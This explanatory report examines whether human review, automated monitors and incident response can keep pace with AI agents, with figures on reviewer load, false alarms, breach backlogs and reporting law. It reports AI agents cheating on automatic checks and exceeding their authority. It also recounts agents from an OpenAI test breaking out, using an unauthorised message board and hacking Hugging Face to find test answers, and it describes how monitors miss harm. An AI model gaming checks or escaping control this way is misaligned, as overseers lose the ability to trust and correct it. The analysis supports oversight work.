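### The workload of supervision

A person can approve each action before an agent takes it, review the agent's finished work, or watch its logs with the power to stop it.

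Suppose a company runs 20 agents and each takes 30 actions an hour. If checking an action takes one minute, approving all 600 takes ten hours of work every hour, so the company needs ten full-time reviewers.

It could check a random 5 per cent instead. That is 30 actions an hour, or half of one reviewer's time, but each harmful action has a 95 per cent chance of going unchecked. If an agent wrongly deletes a database once a year, the reviewer will probably miss it. Sampling is better at detecting harmful actions that happen often. If 1 per cent of all actions are harmful, the agents take 48 harmful actions in an eight-hour day, and the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91 per cent.

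Reviewing finished work takes fewer people than approving every action. Suppose each agent's 30 actions add up to one piece of work that takes 12 minutes to read. Four reviewers can read all of it, and they can judge whether the parts fit together, which is hard to tell from single commands. But they see a payment only after the agent has sent it, so this kind of review suits programming better than payments.

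If one person can watch the logs of ten agents, the company needs only two people. Each would see a new action every 12 seconds and have to recognise a harmful one in time to stop it. Experienced Claude Code users have moved towards this kind of supervision, approving less and interrupting more.

| Supervision | Reviewers for 20 agents | Reviewers for 200 agents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
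| Approving every action | 10 | 100 | Harm that no single action reveals |
| Checking a random 5 per cent | 0.5 | 5 | Rare harmful actions |
| Reading finished work | 4 | 40 | Actions that take effect at once |
| Watching logs | 2 | 20 | Harm that happens faster than a person can react |

### Approval out of habit

These figures depend on reviewers checking the six-hundredth action as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that they don't, and that asking for more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe. It compares two guards, programs that decide when a coding agent needs a person's permission. One requests permission five times and the other hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", and so is likely to approve a harmful request too.

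Asking a reviewer to check more of an agent's actions can make it less likely that a harmful one is stopped. As an invented example, suppose one of an agent's 300 actions is harmful. If a guard sends the reviewer only the five most suspicious actions, the harmful one is among them 70 per cent of the time. An alert reviewer then recognises it 90 per cent of the time, so it is stopped in 63 per cent of cases. If the guard sends all 300, the harmful action is always included, but the reviewer tires and catches it only 20 per cent of the time. The best number of actions to send depends on how well the guard picks them and how quickly the reviewer tires.

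*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the user's files, so approving it was partly guesswork. Some reports involved both. Since people seldom report approvals that work, these numbers can't show how often approval fails.

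Repeated approval is also poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Some permission systems use past decisions to predict what a user will allow, so they could keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired. Participants also described agents that did more than the task required while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use, so limiting where an agent may work doesn't prevent this.

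*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that employers rotate reviewers between tasks, have them practise the work without AI, and plant errors to see whether they notice. It also proposes that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. These measures seem sensible, but they take time. If reviewers spend a quarter of their hours on breaks and practice, the company in the example needs 14 people instead of ten to approve every action.

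Better approval tools can also take longer to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon system that lets a person change an action's details or add information before it goes ahead. This is more useful than a yes-or-no choice, but the reviewer has to understand the action well enough to correct it.

### What happened to one company's reviewers

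*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on supervision during a rapid rise in AI use. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

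The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

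The total amount of human review still grew. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, about 39 received a human comment and 11 received no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, of which about 65 received a human comment and 99 received no human review. The number of changes with a human comment therefore grew by about two thirds, while the number with no human review grew ninefold. This is close to the earlier illustration, in which supervision grows steadily but use grows much faster.

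He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the human reviewers had been catching few serious mistakes, or the automated reviewers caught most of the same mistakes. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and they don't show whether the code will be harder to maintain. Reviewers may also approve a good change without comment after reading it carefully. Still, habit is a plausible explanation here because nearly all of the extra load went into approvals without comment.

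### Review in open projects

Public software projects review agents' changes less thoroughly than people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had written for popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Agents alone had reviewed another 23 per cent, and people had helped review the remaining 16 per cent. The true human share may be higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment.

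These projects seem to be adapting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review of agents' changes is becoming more common. In projects that merge some changes without review, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. This suggests that maintainers concentrate on the changes they consider riskier. That is a reasonable use of limited time, though a bad test can let later mistakes through.

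Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes longer to review. A study by He and colleagues found that it took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, with no more rounds of revision. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the median time to merge was shorter for agents' changes than for people's in every month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code. Part of the disagreement may come from the mix of changes. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, whereas a simple median can fall because agents submit many small changes that nobody examines closely.

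### How Anthropic reviews Claude's code

Anthropic is probably the most advanced adopter that publishes figures. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, it said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The second figure measures the amount of code, which need not be equally useful, although TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls the increase a rise in productivity.

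The increase was also recent. The Decoder reported that output per engineer in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, faster than any company could hire and train reviewers.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 in September. The September figure looks more like a one-day peak than an average, because *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day early that month and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. If a person spent ten minutes on each change, Anthropic would have needed about 52 full-time reviewers in May, 354 in early September and more than 600 on the peak day.

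Anthropic's engineers don't try to read every code change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the process used by that team, which keeps its code separately. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent with no memory of the work reviews the result. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review looks for security problems. Another program estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always require a person's approval. After merging, staff use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that causes trouble.

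The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40 per cent. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 per cent, the team would still have undone a fifth more changes than before. Even so, this is a better result than one would expect under the stored-risk view for such a fast rise. However, the figures come from the company that sells the tool, and they cover only mistakes noticed within a few months.

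Human review at Anthropic was not very thorough before the company introduced its automated reviewer. Only 16 per cent of changes received substantive comments then, compared with 54 per cent afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Approving a change was still a human decision, according to the same post, but under the process that Wang and colleagues describe, a low-risk change can go through with no human approver.

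Code review is also meant to keep people familiar with the software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of the code. That is true of most large programs. But if people read less and less of the code, there may be parts that nobody understands, and the team will discover this when one fails.

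### Whether automated monitors can grow with the agents

The main reply to worries about supervision is that software can do most of the supervising. Automated monitors run on the same chips as agents, so a firm that doubles its agents can double its monitors too. Use of these monitors is already growing fast. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that the company's Copilot assistant had carried out more than 60 million code reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year. More computing power can also make each review better. Anthropic's product lead for Claude Code told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the team had compared how many bugs different numbers of review agents found, and had chosen the most thorough version.

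The cost seems manageable. Anthropic says one of its automated reviews generally costs customers $15 to $25, so reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000. Human review would cost more, since ten minutes of an engineer's time costs about $33 at the $400,000 salary Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. A firm that always spent a fifth of its computing budget on monitoring could expand monitoring as fast as its use of agents. But chips that run monitors can't run more agents, so in a shortage the firm would be tempted to cut monitoring's share to a tenth.

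False alarms limit how much human work the monitors save. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. People then have to check about 10,000 actions instead of a million, but fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Reviewers would soon expect every alarm to be false, and might dismiss the real ones. If agents took ten million actions, a firm could buy enough chips to monitor them all, but it would also get ten times as many alarms. To keep the human workload roughly the same, it would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, which requires a better monitor rather than more copies of the old one.

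Copies of one model also tend to miss the same things. Suppose a reviewing agent misses a fifth of serious bugs. If five agents made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only about 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵). If they all missed the same bugs, they would still miss a fifth, however many agents were added.

The programmer paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. On 51 occasions in paddo's own projects, another company's model reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed. On 29 of them it found at least one serious bug, including one that made the software count a refund twice. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. The numbers are rough, since a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Still, they suggest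 that a different model can add more to a review than another copy of the same one. Only a few companies make models good enough for this, so a firm can't keep adding different models as it adds chips.

Automated reviews can also create more work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that changes written by bots and reviewed by Copilot had a 21.5 per cent lower merge rate. Copilot may have exposed poor work that maintainers were right to reject, or it may have given them more comments to address before deciding.

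Permission systems for agents have a similar weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automated reviewer whose decisions they can't follow. It also cites research that found automated permission systems missed some cases in which ambiguous instructions led an agent to exceed its authority.

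Agents also cheat on automatic checks, and in 2026 outside evaluators found gaps in the monitoring of AI agents even at leading AI companies.

Automated monitors can probably keep up with the volume of AI work, at least at firms that pay for them. It is less clear that they can keep up with the risk, because people still have to deal with the alarms, improve the monitors and look for what the monitors miss. The case for automated monitoring is strongest in programming, where tests give quick results and firms can undo most mistakes. Firms have far fewer ways to find out that a monitor was wrong when the agent it watches is advising patients.

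### Whether organisations can find and stop their agents

A firm can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with the deployment of autonomous systems. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports the figures, from 202 decision-makers at American public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these companies, 98 per cent had a formal AI policy, but 26 per cent said they couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems.

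With 202 respondents, the margin of error on the second figure is about six percentage points. The true share may well be higher than 26 per cent, because a company that has overlooked an agent may believe that it can find all of them. Smaller firms are probably worse at finding their agents, because they seldom have their own security teams.

The survey has less information on who is responsible for an agent and who can stop it. Of the companies that were testing or using agents, about half had not updated their rules to cover the risks of agents, and 47 per cent said that someone had bypassed the rules at least once to meet a deadline. Where rules were bypassed, the people who were supposed to be able to delay a deployment either didn't use that power or didn't really have it.

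EY doesn't make AI agents, but it sells assurance, which includes checking whether a company's controls work, so it has an interest in finding that they don't. It also has an interest in the survey's most encouraging result, that 92 per cent of companies that put deployments through a formal review found problems. Still, those reviews changed decisions about deployment, which a written policy can't do alone.

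Other surveys suggest the same but are harder to interpret. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. The 87% figure is less informative, since almost any manager would agree that controls could be better. In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), "out of scope" could mean anything from an unnecessary file to an unauthorised payment.

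A company could learn more by picking one of its agents at random, asking who is responsible for it, and timing how long that person takes to shut it down.

### Targeting in the Iran war

Even when one person has clear authority to say no, decisions can come too fast for them to use it. This may have happened in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, although the facts are in dispute. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had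 not released its own findings by 26 November.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that pace alone doesn't show whether the review was careful. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and officers may have reviewed some targets before the war began. To judge the supervision, one would need to know how many people checked each target, how long they had, and how often they rejected one.

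The reported causes also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who saw only the same records could have studied them for an hour and still approved the strike. To catch the error, someone would have had to check how old the information was or look for a newer source. If officers ignored warnings, they had the information but failed to act on it. Over-reliance on AI could have made either mistake more likely, because people who expect a system to be right have less reason to look further.

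Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

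## Whether incident response keeps up

Incident response begins after supervision has missed a harmful action. Software can speed up much of it, but the steps that require a person limit how many incidents an organisation can handle in a week. These steps therefore matter most when incidents rise suddenly.

### Which steps wait for a person

Suppose a thief's AI agent enters a company's network at two in the morning with a stolen password. Monitoring software may detect it within seconds, although someone may have to judge whether the alarm is real. To contain the break-in, the company has to lock the stolen account and disconnect the affected machines. A program can do that in seconds, while an engineer who has to wake up and log in might take an hour. The company then has to restore damaged files, close the gap the thief used and check that the thief left no other way in. Someone also has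 to establish what happened and whose data the thief took, then sign a report that the company may have to defend in court.

| Stage | What software can do quickly | What usually waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flag unusual activity | Judging an ambiguous alarm |
| Containment | Lock accounts and isolate machines | Shutting down a system that customers or patients depend on |
| Repair | Draft a fix and restore copies of files | Deciding when to interrupt a live service |
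| Reporting | Collect logs and write a first draft | Establishing who was responsible and signing the report |

Night shifts and rehearsals can shorten some of these waits, but decisions that someone has to answer for are harder to speed up. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that this need for accountability stops defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning. An attacker's program gets a clear signal, because a break-in either works or fails, and failure has few consequences. Defenders have no such signal, since a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that a person has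 to weigh each defensive action and that autonomous defence cannot yet be relied on.

The FBI seems to disagree with the NCSC, but their positions are closer than they look. In a warning on 5 December, the FBI urged organisations to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and to have staff review the response afterwards. It still wants people to approve payments, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The NCSC's framework for judging automation considers how far an action reaches and whether staff can reverse it, and staff can easily unlock a locked account.

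A simple calculation shows where automatic containment makes sense. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the damage a company avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is 100,000 dollars. If wrongly locking one employee's account costs 500 dollars, automatic locking pays even if only one alarm in 200 is real. If wrongly stopping a hospital's records system costs 200,000 dollars, two alarms in three have to be real for automatic stopping to pay. In the earlier example of a monitor watching a million actions, slightly fewer than one alarm in 100 was real, which is enough to justify locking accounts but far too few to justify stopping the records system. Attackers who learn the rule can also set off alarms to lock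 out staff.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers adopted AI agents before most firms did, which makes the autumn of 2026 the nearest thing to a natural test of incident response. Few of the usual delays in adoption apply to criminals, who need no approval from a regulator or purchasing department and can tolerate an unreliable agent. An agent that breaks into only 2 per cent of the companies it tries has a 98 per cent chance of getting into at least one of 200.

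The tool that attracted the most attention was ARTEX, a free AI framework for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on 8 October but kept spreading. Of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

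On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency largely blamed the wide availability of frameworks for such attacks, combined with cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. This looks like a deployment overhang closing within months, as people combined tools that anyone could obtain. But open models were also improving, so some of the rise may come from new capabilities.

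The American warnings fit this account but add little data. The FBI said campaigns using AI had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The tools mainly let each attacker attempt more.

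The NCSC found that good security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Current attack frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warns that later ones may be stealthier. This evidence suggests that most victims failed before incident response began, for example by leaving an old password valid or a system open to the internet.

But attacks can overwhelm the people who respond to them even when each one was preventable. An AI agent can now find a forgotten access key in minutes that nobody would otherwise have found for years, so attackers can reach many neglected systems at about the same time. The owners can't do years of postponed maintenance in a month, and those whose systems are broken into all need the same investigators.

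The authorities were also slow to see or announce the change. The FBI did not issue an alert about ARTEX until 13 November, although it dated the misuse to at least August. On 3 November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise in attacks to September. The two statements may not conflict, because the first concerned new flaws and the second attacks on old weaknesses. If they do describe the same attacks, the agency took about two months to recognise them.

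Meanwhile, clues about attackers go out of date. The FBI's December notice lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but warns that cloud companies reassign addresses, so a defender who blocks an old one may cut off an innocent customer. Attackers can also relabel their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized".

### A backlog worked from Japan's figures

Japan has published more useful numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 reports in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan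 since April* (2026).

October's reports therefore arrived at about 52 a day, five times September's rate. If Japan's investigators could together complete ten cases a day, they would have completed 160 after 16 days, and about 670 would be waiting. The figure of ten a day is invented for illustration and is not an estimate of Japan's capacity.

If new reports then fell to 200 a month, or about 6.7 a day, the investigators could handle only 3.3 old cases a day, and clearing the backlog would take about 200 days. The published totals imply that the actual average from April to June was lower, between 118 and 187 reports a month. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about 110 to 175 days.

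| Assumed capacity | Reports after mid-October | Cases waiting after 16 days | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 200 a month | 670 | About 200 days |
| 20 a day | 200 a month | 510 | About 38 days |
| 10 a day | 303 a month, as in September | 670 | Never |

Doubling capacity cuts the recovery time by four fifths, because all the extra capacity can go to old cases. But investigators who were only just keeping up in September would never catch up unless reports fell below that month's level. A short surge can therefore leave a long queue, and its length depends mostly on how much spare capacity there was beforehand.

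Investigators would start with the largest breaches. Of the 830 breaches, 22 affected more than a million people each, and a team that finished ten a day could handle those in just over two days. At least 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people, and many of those could wait. But a company often doesn't know how large a breach is when it first reports it, and a small breach may give the thief a password to a more important system.

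The queue might also be shorter because one investigation could cover several reports, such as those from customers of the same breached cloud provider. If each investigation covered two reports on average, 255 would be waiting after 16 days, and clearing them would take about 38 days. But Xinhua notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the real number of breaches was probably higher.

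AI's involvement in many of these breaches is only suspected. Some of the increase may also come from companies looking harder for intruders after hearing about other victims. Some of the delay was unrelated to the number of attacks. In News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*, security experts say that slow decisions inside Japanese organisations let damage spread. Hiring more investigators would not help if managers took three days to agree to disconnect a server.

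### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can also create more repair work before any attack takes place. In May, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that AI could uncover so many flaws in a short time that software makers would release a large number of fixes together, in a "patch wave" (ThaiCERT, *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery*, 2026).

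Something like that wave had arrived by November. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Makers can therefore repair software quickly once they know about its flaws, but these figures don't measure how quickly owners install the repairs, which is often the slower step.

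The number of flaws also overstates the owners' workload, since one update can fix hundreds. The Linux project gives a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so many of the thousand were probably minor. Owners' workload depends more on how often updates arrive and how long each takes to test. Suppose a hospital has 100 systems and spends half an hour testing each one after an update. Testing would take 50 hours a month if updates were monthly and about 217 if they were weekly.

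A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose system owners install an update 10 days after its release, and attackers need 14 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. The owners are protected four days before the attackers are ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same owners are exposed for nine days. Even if they halve their time to five days, they are still exposed for four.

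This explains why the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to install patches within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. The agency gave the advice after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. Fast patching leaves less time for testing, though, and Chismon's example of a harmful defensive action was a patch that disables a company's remote access. An office can usually take that risk, but a hospital may prefer to disconnect a system from the internet until it has tested the update, which is the other half of the NCSC's advice.

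Defenders benefit from the same tools, and a software maker's patch protects everyone who installs it. Martin said that patches were already appearing at record rates in September without a comparable rise in attacks, and British officials said much the same about exploitation in early November. Software makers may have been fixing new flaws before many attackers used them, at least in those months. The attacks that did increase targeted old weaknesses, such as exposed keys and uninstalled updates, which software makers cannot fix for the owner.

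Defensive AI inside organisations is less advanced. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon suggests that most organisations start with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports about new threats for human analysts. He says that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use is still an unsolved problem.

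In the longer run, the balance depends on whether programmers add flaws faster than AI helps remove them. Suppose a large body of software contains 10,000 flaws, AI helps its makers fix 1,000 a month, and new code adds 200 a month. The makers would clear the flaws in about a year. If coding agents let them write six times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, new code would add 1,200 flaws a month, and the total would grow.

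### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how long each stage of a response can take when an AI system itself misbehaves. The attack arose in OpenAI's internal testing, not in customers' use of its products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic software, explains that OpenAI had also switched off the refusals that normally discourage its models from hacking.

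The agents got into part of the systems Hugging Face uses to serve its customers and looked there for the answers to a test. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal.

OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, about seven weeks after that first observation.

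Containment was much faster. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. Hugging Face had begun using AI to reconstruct the attack before the two companies made contact, which is an example of defenders gaining from the technology. But Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it or who was running that model. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own on 21 July, five days after the announcement.

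The full extent of the attack on Hugging Face wasn't established until 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible.

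| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the first sighting of suspicious behaviour to public disclosure | 7 weeks |
| From disclosure to OpenAI naming its own agents | 5 days |
| From disclosure to the technical reports | 6 weeks |

OpenAI could afford to call in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike, and it had records of what its agents did. Most firms would have neither the outside help nor the records. Experts can also carry out only a limited number of such investigations. If one takes a team five weeks and a country has 20 qualified teams, they can complete about 200 a year, roughly a quarter of the number of breaches reported to Japan's regulator in 16 days. Most breaches need far less work, but an incident involving many agents may not look complicated until someone has investigated it.

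OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat includes centralised incident response and more monitoring. A central process would have helped with the May sighting, which one team made but the company did not recognise as important. Other developers have reason to make similar changes, since Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most cases across the four companies, the models got in by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

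### Who has to report an AI incident

The main laws on AI incidents apply to developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has one rule for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. A voluntary EU code of practice adds specific deadlines to the rule for general-purpose models. Japan's rule on leaks of personal data is older and applies whether or not AI was involved.

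| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, imminent danger to life | Developers of frontier models | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
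| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| EU, high-risk systems | The companies that provide them | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious disruption of infrastructure |
| Japan, leaks of personal data | Businesses that hold the data | Personal Information Protection Commission | 3 to 5 days |

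In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start of the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

These rules fit the deployment overhang poorly, because the overhang closes mainly when ordinary firms give existing models more to do. If a wholesaler's AI agent pays a thousand false invoices, neither California's law nor the EU's rule on powerful models requires the wholesaler to report it. If the agent had leaked customers' data, European data protection law might have required the wholesaler to tell a regulator within 72 hours. A harmful mistake that exposes no personal data may never appear in an official count.

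Even the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside both main laws, California's and the EU's. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers some cases of death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Only the last could apply here, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke. Lawyers could argue about whether a test of hacking skill was designed to provoke an escape. The EU's Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal prototype.

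A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, but the state's AI law gives it no power to switch off a model. The attorney general can seek fines of up to a million dollars for each violation, which may encourage companies to report but won't contain an attack. The European AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, impose fines and order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

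Both would usually act after the emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days, so a developer could have waited until it was over and still met California's 15-day deadline. Shorter deadlines would help only if the office had people on duty who could warn other likely victims. Meeting them would also take staff away from containment during the first days, when the facts are least certain. A short first notice followed by a fuller report reduces that burden. European cybersecurity law already requires this in important sectors such as energy and health, with an early warning due within 24 hours and more detail within 72.

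Incident reports that arrive too late to help the first victim can still reveal a surge when they are counted together. Japan's commission published preliminary breach statistics for the first time that autumn, about two weeks after the period they covered. The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, then promised a package of emergency measures. California's law requires only an annual, anonymised summary of its incident reports, starting in January 2027, so a surge there in February could stay out of the official figures for almost a year.
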